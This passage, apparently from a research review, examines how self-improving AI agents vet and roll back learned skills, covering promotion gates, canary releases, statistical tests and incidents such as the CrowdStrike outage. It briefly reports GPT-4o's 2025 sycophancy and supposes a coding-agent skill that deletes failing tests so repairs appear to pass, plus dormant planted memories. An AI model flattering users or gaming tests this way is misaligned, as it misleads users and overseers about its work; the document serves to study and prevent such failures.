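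To see which parts of the gate mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and measured the score after round five. With the full gate, the score was 72 per cent, compared with 62 without the replay and 64 without joint selection. Removing the model's reading of the text lowered the score by four points, and removing the format check lowered it by two, which is one task in 50. The joint selection result is the best evidence that harmless-looking skills conflict in practice, because all 58 skills in that run's prompt had passed the individual checks and the agent still did worse than with 37. Shang and colleagues also say that each check catches largely different skills, but their ablation table gives only final scores and pool sizes, so it doesn't show how far the checks overlap.

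These scores come from the 50 tasks that the agent used to write its skills, and Shang and colleagues call them an optimistic upper bound. On the 25 test tasks, the gated skills raised the same model's success rate from 32 to 44 per cent, a gain of 12 points compared with 26 on the 50 learning tasks. The gains of 8 to 16 points when five models used the frozen skills also come from these test tasks. They suggest that the skills contain general advice that other models can follow, but they can't show that the gate was responsible, because the study gives no score for the ungated pool on the same 25 tasks.

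The only comparison of the two pools on new tasks uses InterCode, a set of 200 instructions that the agent must translate into single shell commands. The agent solved 57.5 per cent with the three starting skills, 65.5 per cent with the ungated pool and 69.0 per cent with the gated one. The ungated pool therefore helped even though it was supposedly contaminated, and the gated pool's lead of seven tasks could be due to chance. Shang and colleagues explain that short tasks use few skills and give errors little room to build up. That is plausible, but the evidence for a large benefit from gating still comes only from the learning tasks.

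The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap in the middle rounds. The study reports one five-round history for each condition, and the ungated run's fall from 62 to 50 per cent amounts to six tasks. A second ungated run might peak in a different round, or keep rising. Shang and colleagues therefore go too far when they reply that the shapes of the two curves matter more than any single round, and that 50 tasks could not produce such different trends by chance. The gap between the conditions in the final round is harder to explain by chance. Repeating the whole experiment, with both pools scored on the test tasks, would settle most of the doubt.

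### Whether deletion can repair the damage

In the same study, Shang and colleagues tried removing harmful skills after they had taken effect. By round five, the ungated agent's success rate had fallen 12.3 points from its peak. The researchers deleted eight skills that they had identified as the original sources of harm, which recovered 1.7 points. They then also deleted the skills descended from those eight, using ancestry information that a real system would lack, and recovered another 5.0 points. Neither step recovered the remaining 5.6. In one case, a faulty round-three skill for handling conflicts in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, had influenced two round-four skills for merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the original skill, the agent still failed four of the seven Git tasks in the test set.

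The evidence from Shang and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that contamination is structurally irreversible and that a gate before promotion is therefore necessary. They argue formally that deleting a bad skill alone does worse than deleting it along with its descendants, provided at least one descendant inherited the flaw. This is a good reason to record ancestry, but it doesn't rule out other repairs. The measured recoveries are also tiny compared with the uncertainty. A difference of 1.7 points is two or three attempts out of 150.

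The study's cleanup also does not seem to match its definition of a descendant. A skill counts as a descendant of another if the agent had the other in view when writing it. The ungated agent had every earlier skill in view, so the descendants of a round-three skill are all the skills from rounds four and five. Deleting the bad skill and its descendants would leave the rest of the round-three pool. The agent scored about 62 per cent with the full round-three pool, but only about 57 per cent after the cleanup. So the cleanup presumably removed some other set of skills, chosen by a narrower judgement of what had inherited the fault.

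Restoring a saved copy of the round-three pool would be a more direct repair. The model's weights had not changed and the skills were plain text, so loading the same 105 skills should bring back the same agent, with a success rate of about 62 per cent, apart from random variation. The experiment only tested deleting items from the final pool, so the description of the loss as irrecoverable applies only to that method.

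Restoring the copy also removes everything useful among the 74 skills from rounds four and five. It works only if somebody kept the copy and measured each round well enough to know that round three was the best. The faulty Git skill dates from round three too, so it would still be in the restored pool, and an agent that resumed learning without a gate could copy the same mistake again.

The better argument for the gate is therefore that the gated agent kept learning and reached 72 per cent, whereas stopping the ungated agent at its peak, or going back to that peak later, gives 62. This advantage holds only on the learning tasks, but the argument doesn't depend on the damage being permanent. A developer can also use both methods, testing each candidate and saving every approved version.

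### FinSkillOps and its three conditions

A gate that allows some regressions in exchange for a higher average may be acceptable for a research benchmark, but less so for an analyst who gets a wrong answer today to a question the system answered correctly yesterday. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for a system that answers questions about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When the system answers wrongly, a model checks the answer against the filing and diagnoses the error, such as a figure from the wrong year. If the same type of error recurs often enough, a model drafts a skill with instructions, including when to use it and when not to.

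Let $S$ be the current set of skills and $S'$ the set after adding or revising the candidate $s'$. Promotion requires all of the following:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{V}(S') > \mathrm{Acc}_{V}(S), \qquad \mathrm{Reg}_{P}(S',S) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{FalseTrig}(s') = 0.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}_{V}$ is the share of correct answers on $V$, a set of questions that show the error the skill is meant to fix. A candidate that sounds sensible but doesn't fix the error fails this test. $\mathrm{Reg}_{P}$ counts the answers on a protected set $P$ that were correct before the change but aren't afterwards, so a skill fails if it breaks even one of them, however many others it repairs. $\mathrm{FalseTrig}$ counts how often the skill activates on *negative controls*, which are questions outside its scope. A skill that activates too widely can fail this test even if it leaves the answers unchanged.

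For the coding agent, $V$ would contain test suites that fail because of a missing column, and $P$ would contain repairs the agent already makes correctly. A negative control would be a task with the same error message on a database that several teams share. The migration skill would repair the suites in $V$ and might well break nothing in $P$. It would activate on the negative control and fail, but only if someone had thought to include such a task.

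Ma and colleagues ran the system for twelve rounds, with 300 questions for finding errors and testing repairs, 120 in the protected set and 200 for monitoring. The system proposed 33 skills and promoted six. One of the six made the system match figures to the right period. It cut errors of that type from 23 to 7 on its target questions and broke no protected answers. Testing on the protected set stopped five candidates, which together caused seven regressions. One of these, Table Row Lock, prevented the system from adding up figures across table rows when a question required it. Another broke questions down into steps, which helped with the complicated questions it was meant for, but it also split up simple ones and misdirected the search for evidence.

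A skill for combining evidence from several passages needed three attempts. The version in round nine reduced its target errors from eight to five but broke one protected answer. A rule based only on target errors would have promoted it. The revision in round ten broke nothing, but it didn't activate consistently, so the gate withheld it. In round twelve, after an upgrade to the diagnosis step, a new version cut the errors from eight to two, and the gate promoted it.

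Unlike Yang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues also tested their system with part of the gate removed. In a separate experiment on 114 questions, they ran it without the protected set. The skills' average gain in the share of correct answers on their own target questions rose from 62 to 78 points. But three regressions got through, and the overall score fell from 4.55 to 4.32 on a scale of 0 to 5. The 95 per cent interval for that loss runs from 0.05 to 0.41. On two public benchmarks the loss was about 0.1, with intervals that include zero. The protected set probably helps, but the size of the benefit is unclear. The experiment also shows that a target score can be misleading, since the version with the better target score gave worse answers overall.

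Over the twelve rounds, the share of wrong or incomplete answers on the monitoring questions fell from 20.0 to 12.5 per cent. It is unclear how much of this drop came from the skills, because the developers also changed how the system chose which skills to load and how it diagnosed errors, and they looked at the same 200 questions after every round. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that their logs of candidates and decisions are incomplete, which makes the gate's individual decisions hard to verify.

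A rule that forbids any regression will also reject good skills. If random variation alone turned one correct answer in a hundred into a wrong one, a harmless candidate would fail a protected set of 90 correct answers about 60 per cent of the time. The system reduces this variation by generating answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word. Even so, 27 of the 33 proposals never took effect, for reasons including regressions and overlap with existing skills, and only four skills were active at the end. Four skills may be enough for a specialised system whose errors fall into a few types, but they would add little to a general coding agent that has to learn the conventions of fifty repositories.

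The twelve-round record includes conflicts of the kind joint selection is meant to catch. In round eight, a candidate required the system to give no answer whenever the evidence conflicted, while an existing skill required it to explain the gap and answer as far as the evidence allowed. A text check found the contradiction before any test ran. Another conflict, in which instructions for calculations overrode instructions for stating units, appeared only when two promoted skills were active together. The developers kept both skills and gave the calculation skill priority on questions that need a calculation. Because the gate tests each candidate alongside all the active skills, it can also catch a conflict that breaks a protected answer, but it will miss a conflict between two skills that no protected question activates together.

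Every update to an agent's memories or skills has to be tested, whichever part of the system makes it. Ma and colleagues tried an adapted version of SkillOpt on company filings. In six steps, its optimiser never submitted an edit for validation, often because it attributed the errors to missing evidence, which a better skill couldn't fix. But the developers had also switched on a separate update at the end of each pass through the training questions, and had turned off validation for it. Accuracy went from 68 to 67 per cent on 100 questions. That difference is too small to show harm, but the setup shows how a system with strict validation for some updates can still change its skills without a test. In Yang and colleagues' original design, the end-of-pass update also has to pass validation.

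Negative controls are the least tested of the three conditions. None of the 31 candidates named in the record is listed as failing them, so it isn't clear what they add to the other checks. They also missed at least one problem. The calculation skill passed the gate in round five after cutting its target errors from eleven to four. In round eleven, monitoring of the live system showed that the skill was activating on simple year-on-year questions that didn't need it, and the developers narrowed its trigger without changing its instructions.

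## The case for releasing gradually and rolling back

Engineers who release software gradually expect some problems to appear only after release, as the calculation skill's overly broad trigger did. They doubt that longer testing beforehand would help much, because test tasks come from past work, and next month's sessions will involve databases and requests that the tests didn't cover. Slow approval can also make changes riskier. If each approval takes two weeks, developers save up their changes and submit forty at once, and if the agent then gets worse, nobody knows which change caused it.

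Changes to stored text are also easy to reverse. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out that an operator can correct or delete a memory without retraining the model. They suggest putting new information in memory first, observing how the system uses it, and retraining the weights only on what proves stable. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment to test it.

### How a staged release works

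A staged release begins with a *versioned artefact*, a numbered package that nobody edits after it is created. For an agent, the package should include specific versions of the model, the harness and the whole store, because each affects how the others behave. Each session loads the package selected in a central setting and records its number in the session log. To roll back, an engineer changes the setting to an earlier number, which takes seconds and does not require understanding the fault first.

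Engineers first run the package in *staging*, a copy of the working environment without real users. They may then do a *shadow run*, in which the new version receives copies of real requests while users see only the old version's answers. Abbas and colleagues propose comparing two versions by the share of requests on which they choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or authorising an action. Engineers can then inspect those requests, since a high share doesn't prove that the new version is worse.

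Shadow runs suit a system that only answers questions. If two versions of an agent both act on a request to email a customer, the customer gets two emails. The shadow version therefore has to work in a sandbox or only log what it would have done. In a long task, it never sees the real result of its first step, so its later steps are weaker evidence of how it would behave in use.

In a canary release, a small share of users start using the new version. Engineers decide beforehand what to measure and which results will trigger an automatic halt, which returns those users to the old version. If nothing triggers the halt, the release widens in steps, perhaps from 5 per cent of users to 25 and then to everyone.

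### One canary in numbers

Take the company with 200 engineers again, and assume that each runs ten agent sessions a day, or 2,000 in all. Ten engineers receive a new version of the skill store, which gives the canary 100 sessions a day. With the old store, engineers discard 10 per cent of the agent's repairs. The team wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the new store raises that rate, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of halting a harmless change. If $p_0$ is the old failure rate and $p_1$ the new one, the canary needs roughly

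$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

sessions. The formula treats the old rate as known, which is reasonable here because the other 190 engineers keep measuring it.

| Failure rate with the new store | Sessions needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | under 1 |
| 15% | 250 | 2.5 |
| 12% | 1,500 | 15 |
| 11% | 5,700 | 57 |

A canary therefore detects large rises quickly but hardly detects small ones. The real numbers would be higher, because one engineer's sessions resemble each other and ten engineers may not be typical. The formula also applies only if the team checks the result once. If the team checked every morning and halted at the first bad result, it would stop many harmless changes, unless it used a test designed for repeated checks.

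Detecting a fault takes as many sessions in the canary as in a full release, which would produce 250 in about an hour. The canary's advantage is that fewer sessions use the new version while the team waits for results. If engineers discover bad repairs a day later, a full release will have produced another 2,000 sessions and about 100 extra failures, compared with 100 sessions and five extra failures in the canary.

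A small canary release can easily miss rare harms. If a skill damages a shared database in one session in a thousand, a canary of 250 sessions has only a 22 per cent chance of including a session where this happens. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 sessions, which would cause the damage three times on average.

### Research on external approval

The claim that slow approval makes changes riskier rests largely on surveys by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google that studies how organisations deliver software. In *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) drew on six years of work and data from over 31,000 professionals, and used cluster analysis to group teams by performance. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on Martin Fowler's website, the fastest teams released changes many times a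 day, and less than 15 per cent of their changes failed. The slowest teams took months to release a change, and 46 to 60 per cent of their changes failed.

The researchers also asked about external approval, where a senior manager or a committee called a change advisory board must agree before a team can release. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that more formal external review went with fewer failed changes. The data supported the hypothesis that extra approvals slow delivery and lead to larger, less frequent releases that affect the live system more. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, calls approval by an external body worse than having no approval process. Its evidence for this is about speed and recovery time, as it found no correlation between external approval and the failure rate.

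These are correlations from a survey, and the cause could run the other way. DORA says that organisations often add approvals after stability problems. Teams with unreliable software would then have more approvals because their changes fail, which would make approval look less useful than it is.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms had made to their live systems in 2019, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* reports higher success rates at firms that released smaller changes more often. Advisory boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes in the review, and at some firms the board had never rejected one, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes in *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Yet major changes were twice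 as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, since teams may repair weak proposals before submitting them. The FCA suggests that the boards may do more "flight control" than checking, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

None of this supports removing every check before release. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. In Forrester's *The New Change Management*, effective change management correlates strongly with system availability, but sending every change to a board doesn't correlate with availability. The evidence therefore counts against a committee that meets every fortnight to read forty drafts. DORA's alternative to the board is automated tests and review by a colleague who didn't write the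 change. For an agent's skills, that is closer to a quick held-out test of each candidate than to promoting everything and watching for problems.

### CrowdStrike's untested route

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for attacks. Part of its *sensor*, the program on each computer, runs in the core of Windows, so a fault there can crash the machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. CrowdStrike put new code through automated and manual testing, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules were data files, which CrowdStrike classed as content. A program called the Content Validator checked them, and CrowdStrike released them without a staged rollout so that customers could respond quickly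 to new attacks.

The outage of 19 July 2024 began with one of these files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a type of rule with 21 fields, for which the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never read the missing value. The type had passed a stress test in March, and the rules released in March and April had worked. One of the July rules required a particular value in field 21. It passed validation because the validator was mistakenly written to expect 21 values from the sensor. The sensor then read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

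CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but did not restart those that had crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

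Gradual release would have worked well here, because the failure was obvious and came soon after delivery. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing and now releases new rules to successively wider *rings*, or groups of machines, waiting at each ring to collect measurements. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules. The company now tests every new rule. Previously, it tested one example of each type and relied on the validator to check later ones, which resembles approving a kind of change in advance.

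Agent developers often make a similar distinction between code and content. They may test a new version of a coding agent for weeks, while a note that the agent writes about a user's project takes effect in the next conversation. Yet a note about which database to use or which warnings to ignore can change the agent's behaviour as much as an edit to the code.

### An update that trial users liked

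OpenAI tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with a small group of users before releasing it fully. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that offline tests generally looked good and that these users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But no release test measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of honesty, and OpenAI released the update.

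A developer can roll back weights as well as text. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT‑4o after the updated model flattered people, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

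A larger trial might not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and the fault was that the model did too much to please them. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

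A coding agent could have the same problem with the skill that deletes failing tests. If engineers in the canary don't notice the deletions, they might discard fewer repairs than before, and the automatic rule would then release the skill to everyone.

Wide use did reveal within three days what OpenAI's tests had missed, which supports the argument for learning from real use. However, most of the changes that OpenAI then announced strengthen the checks before release. The company said it would:

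- treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an early "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### MOSS and its health check

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies parts of this approach to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use through chat services such as Slack. MOSS edits the source code of the agent's harness. It collects exchanges that the agent handled badly, either by scanning past sessions or from user complaints, and closes a batch at eight exchanges by default. A separate coding agent diagnoses the problem, plans a fix and writes it, with a review after the plan and another after the code. MOSS then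 runs the new version on the same requests in isolated containers. If the results are good enough, it notifies the user and waits for approval.

Cai and colleagues decided against a canary release because each installation is a single agent with its own sessions, memories and passwords, and running two versions side by side would mean splitting or copying that state. Instead, MOSS replaces the whole agent at once, then checks every five seconds, for up to 90 seconds, whether the program is running and responding. If three checks in a row succeed, MOSS confirms the change. Otherwise, it restores the last version known to work.

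These checks catch a version that crashes but not one that runs normally and gives worse answers. Such a version could pass in about fifteen seconds. A later MOSS scan might detect the worse answers, but the scan feeds the next round of edits and doesn't trigger a return to the old version.

The published trial provides little evidence about this risk. Cai and colleagues gave MOSS four office-work tasks that the agent did badly and set the approval step to accept edits automatically. After one round of edits, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale of 0 to 1, with three runs per task. Only one task passed the benchmark's threshold of 0.75 in all three runs. The study used the same four tasks as the problem to fix and as the final test, and it reports no scores for tasks that the agent already did well.

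The team addresses this gap in a later paper by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, $L$ the contribution of better results on failed tasks to its average score, and $\delta$ the largest average change allowed on tasks that used to succeed. The overall gain is then at least

$$L - (1-Z)\,\delta.$$

If the agent fails a fifth of its tasks and an edit raises the score on those by 0.3, then $L = 0.06$. The edit is sure to help overall if scores on the other tasks change by less than 0.075 on average. Checking this requires testing the edit on previously successful tasks before adoption, so the team addresses the weakness in MOSS with a stronger gate, and uses rollback as a backup.

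### Monitoring after promotion

A skill can also pass its canary and fail months later because something else has changed, as when a procedure for publishing a software package stops working after the company moves to a new server. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of decay in memories that replace several steps of reasoning with a stored answer or program. In the paper's system, a new memory starts in shadow mode, where the agent still works out each answer in full while a verifier checks the stored one. The agent begins to rely on the memory once there is enough evidence that it helps, and the system withdraws the memory when its failures rise.

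Some existing systems use a simple vote. A success adds a point, a failure removes one, and the system deletes the memory at zero. If a change in the facts raises a memory's failure rate from 5 to 25 per cent, three uses in four still succeed, so the vote goes on rising by half a point per use on average. The system may never delete the memory. Zhou and colleagues use a score that counts evidence of trouble:

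$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + f_n), \qquad f_n = \begin{cases} +7 & \text{after a failure} \\ -1 & \text{after a success.} \end{cases}$$

When the memory fails 5 per cent of the time, the score tends to fall by 0.6 per use and stays near zero. When the memory fails 25 per cent of the time, the score tends to rise by one per use until it reaches a threshold and the system withdraws the memory. With a threshold that causes one false alarm in about 160,000 uses, the rule needs 41 checked uses to detect the change. The same kind of score with equal weights needs almost six times as many.

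The researchers tested the method on five open models, using questions about a knowledge base whose facts they edited. Of 156 memories that had become wrong, the two voting systems were still using about half at the end, while a weighted score was using 2 per cent. On real edits to Wikidata, where most changes affected only a small share of a memory's answers, the weighted score left 37 per cent in use and the voting systems left 84 per cent. Yet the voting systems were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because they started using memories without waiting for proof and most of those memories were still mostly right. Zhou and colleagues disclose that AI assistants drafted the proofs and AI referees checked them, so the theorems need independent checking.

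The method reduces harm but doesn't prevent it. In the experiments, the verifier checked one use in ten. At that rate, 41 checks take about 410 uses, and roughly 100 of those give a wrong answer before the system withdraws the memory. The method also needs a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones without error, such as a test suite that the agent can't edit. The method is also slow for rarely used skills. One memory in the study needed 33 checked outcomes before the system trusted it. A skill that an agent uses once a week would take 33 weeks to reach that number, even if someone checked every use.

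### What rollback cannot restore

In the coding agent's canary, one session on the shared database can affect every team, even though only ten engineers have the migration skill. A canary limits how many sessions load a change, but each of those sessions can still harm anything it can reach. Restoring the old skill store doesn't undo changes to the database, and restoring the database from a backup can erase work that other people have done since the backup was made.

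One reply is to limit canary sessions to reversible actions. Abbas and colleagues likewise recommend verifying an irreversible action before the system carries it out. The limit makes the canary safer but less informative. If canary sessions can't touch shared databases, nobody can test whether the skill is dangerous there until the release widens.

Rolling back is also harder when a mistake has been copied. Canary sessions write notes and draft skills, and these may repeat a mistake from the version on trial. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, deleting the original bad skills recovered little of the lost performance. Canary drafts therefore need to stay out of the shared store until the trial ends, or at least be labeled with the version that produced them. This is manageable within one company, but if another company's agent has already imported the skill from a public library,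 the publisher can withdraw its own copy but may not know who else has one.

Some harms also appear after the canary ends. A skill for closing the annual accounts may first run in December, and an attacker can plant a memory that has no effect until a particular request arrives. Other damage happens at once but stays hidden. For example, a skill might lead the agent to write code with a security hole that no one discovers for six months. Rolling back the skill stops the agent from writing more such code, but it doesn't fix the code already in the company's products.

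If session logs record the store version, developers can list and inspect everything the agent did with a faulty version, which makes the damage easier to repair. Two people could check the 250 sessions of a canary release in a few days, but after six months of full release there would be about 250,000 sessions to check.

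## Whether a passing score shows a real improvement

Advance plans, tests before promotion and canary releases all end with someone comparing a score with a pass mark. Suppose the coding agent repairs 60 of 100 held-out test suites with its current skills and 62 with a new skill added. The skill may be useful, but the total can hide regressions, as it can under SkillOpt's rule. The two extra repairs could also be luck, because an agent often gets different results when it attempts the same task twice. If the system tried ten drafts and kept the highest-scoring one, its score probably overstates how good it is. If the system has used the same 100 suites for months, its drafts may now work well on those suites but on few others.

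### Counting wins and regressions separately

The most direct way to find hidden regressions is to compare the two versions task by task. *SAGE* does this for the skill documents that SkillOpt edits, in place of SkillOpt's rule that the average must rise. Both versions attempt every validation task. A task is a win if only the new version solves it and a regression if only the old version does. Tasks that both solve or both fail are ties, and the gate ignores them. With $w$ wins and $\ell$ regressions, the gate calculates a discounted gain,

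$$\Delta_\lambda = w - \lambda \ell, \qquad \lambda \ge 1,$$

and the edit fails unless this is positive. The weight $\lambda$ is the number of wins needed to cancel one regression.

The gate then tests whether luck could explain the result. With equal weights ($\lambda = 1$), a useless edit is as likely to produce a regression as a win, so each task on which the versions differ is like the toss of a fair coin. For a general weight, an edit breaks even when wins make up a share $q_\lambda = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of those tasks. If there are $m = w + \ell$ of them, the probability that a break-even edit would do at least this well is

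$$p_\lambda(w,\ell) = \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(m, q_\lambda) \ge w].$$

(The paper prints a strict inequality, but its statement that $p = 1$ when the versions never differ is true only with $\ge$.) The edit passes only if $p_\lambda$ is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

| Wins | Regressions | Net gain | $p$ with equal weights | $p$ if regressions count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
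| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 3 | 12 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

SkillOpt's rule would accept all five edits in the table. With equal weights, the test accepts only the last two, and with double weight on regressions it accepts only the edit with eight wins and no losses.

The last condition limits the share of previously solved tasks that the edit can break. If the old version solved $n_S$ tasks and the edit breaks $\ell$ of them, $\ell/n_S$ must not exceed a limit $\tau$. Suppose the old version solved 60 tasks, and the edit wins 15 new ones and breaks three. The wins are convincing, but the edit has broken 5 per cent of the tasks the old version solved, so a limit of 2 per cent would reject it. If any condition fails, the agent keeps its current skill.

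To test the gate, the researchers let SkillOpt's optimiser propose edits as usual and changed only the acceptance rule. They compared the two rules in 20 settings, using five benchmarks with four models each. The regression rate (the share of already-solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks) was lower with the new gate in 19 settings and equal in one. With DeepSeek-V4, it fell from 36.5 per cent to 0 on LiveMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions, and from 42.8 per cent to 0 on OfficeQA. Final scores were higher in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. The task-by-task comparison alone, without the significance test, produced 6.2 of those points.

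A gate that accepted nothing would also have a regression rate of zero, and *SAGE* doesn't report how many edits each gate accepted or how the agents scored before any edit. The higher final scores show that the new gate left agents better off than SkillOpt's rule did, but not how much of the difference came from keeping good edits rather than avoiding bad ones. The paper also gives no confidence intervals. Its test needs tasks with a clear pass or fail, and on graded tasks it counts slight and large improvements the same.

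### Random variation over many tests

If two versions of the agent disagree on one task in ten, the difference between their scores on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A useless skill would then score at least two points higher about three times in ten. A significance test at the 5 per cent level cuts that to about one time in twenty for a single comparison, but an agent that keeps proposing edits makes many comparisons. If it tests twenty useless edits independently at that level, the chance that at least one passes is

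$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes an agent in this position as one that "p-hacks itself", like a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and publishes whichever comes out significant. The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models, with at most three billion parameters, to answer mainly school mathematics questions. In each round, another model proposed one edit to the prompt, and the usual rule kept the edit if the score rose on the same 40 questions. ZayxShawn then checked every accepted edit on 120 questions that the rule never used.

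In one experiment, the models answered with some randomness, as deployed agents do, and no large improvement was available. The usual rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of them failed to raise accuracy on the separate questions. The worst-affected model lost 4.9 points. Some of these edits probably had no effect, since the count includes edits that left accuracy unchanged. But an agent that rewrites its own prompt twenty times for no benefit is hard to review, and each rewrite could introduce a fault.

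PACE replaces the comparison of scores with a bet. Each candidate starts with a stake of 1. Every win multiplies the stake by 1.5, every regression halves it, and ties leave it unchanged. The gate promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, the stake isn't expected to grow, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many tasks the agent attempts. Eight straight wins bring the stake to 25.6, while five wins and three regressions leave it at 0.95.

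Unlike with an ordinary significance test, the developer may look at the result after every task and stop as soon as it is clear. The team in the earlier canary example needs a test of this type because it wanted to check its results every morning. ZayxShawn also planted in the prompt a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. PACE accepted that repair and nothing else. For the largest model, accuracy rose by 74 points with PACE and by 54 with the usual rule, which also accepted harmful edits in some runs. When he planted a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them and the usual rule recovered all 18. Each condition had only five runs, on tiny models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a large coding agent, but any strict test risks missing some real gains, as PACE did with those four points.

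PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate separately, so a 5 per cent limit still permits up to ten false promotions on average over 200 useless candidates. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the chance of even one false acceptance across the whole run, and accepts a change only if the evidence for it is strong enough to stay within that limit. Over a long run this is very strict and can block many useful changes.

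Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace. Their method, TRUST, spends an error budget $q$ over a planned number of rounds. If $B_t$ is the budget left before round $t$, $\rho_t$ the fraction to spend and $R_{t-1}$ the number of updates accepted so far, the level for the next test is

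$$\alpha_t = \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1} + 1),$$

up to a fixed maximum, and the candidate needs a stake of $1/\alpha_t$. Take a budget of 10 per cent and 20 rounds with equal shares. The first candidate faces a level of 0.5 per cent and needs a stake of 200, which at PACE's odds takes fourteen straight wins instead of eight. After three accepted updates the level is 2 per cent and a stake of 50 is enough. The gate can afford to relax because one bad update among four is a smaller share than one among one. A language model adjusts the fractions before each test, so that promising candidates get more of the budget.

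Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 45.6 per cent of the updates accepted under the usual rule made the agent worse, compared with 2.8 per cent under TRUST. Gao and colleagues also report that TRUST produced the largest average gain of the gates they compared, 24.8 points. If that result holds elsewhere, developers can use a careful gate without slowing the agent's improvement. However, TRUST's guarantee covers only losses larger than a tolerance that the developer sets.

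### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose a system drafts ten skills, tests each on the same 100 tasks and promotes the one with the highest score. If none of them has any effect and their errors are independent, the best will on average look 1.54 standard errors better than the current version. With a standard error of 3.2 points, that is an apparent gain of nearly five points. *SAGE* calls this the Optimizer's Curse. The winner's score is biased upwards even when each candidate's score is unbiased, because the system picked it partly for its luck. Retesting the winner on tasks not used to choose it removes the bias.

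*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving an agent more candidates to choose from. The agents learned to trade in simulated markets, built from public cryptocurrency data and generated price histories, and kept what they learned as memories or skills. After each choice, the researchers tested every candidate, including the rejected ones, on market episodes that had not been used for selection. With four candidates instead of one, the best candidate's gain on the benchmark's trading score was 0.50 larger, but the gap between the best candidate and what the system kept also grew, by 0.16. The agents did slightly better in markets that resembled their training and much worse (by 1.46) in markets with a different presentation or different opponents.

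They also compared an open acceptance rule with a safeguarded one that required an improvement and checked for regressions on earlier cases.

| | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better candidates missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Agreement between validation and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

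The last row shows that the safeguards didn't make the validation results any better at predicting performance on new episodes. They halved the harm mostly by accepting fewer updates, which also meant the agent missed improvements. That trade-off is reasonable for an agent that can damage a shared database, but the lower rate of harmful updates doesn't prove that the gate has become better at identifying good ones.

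### Following one ability through every update

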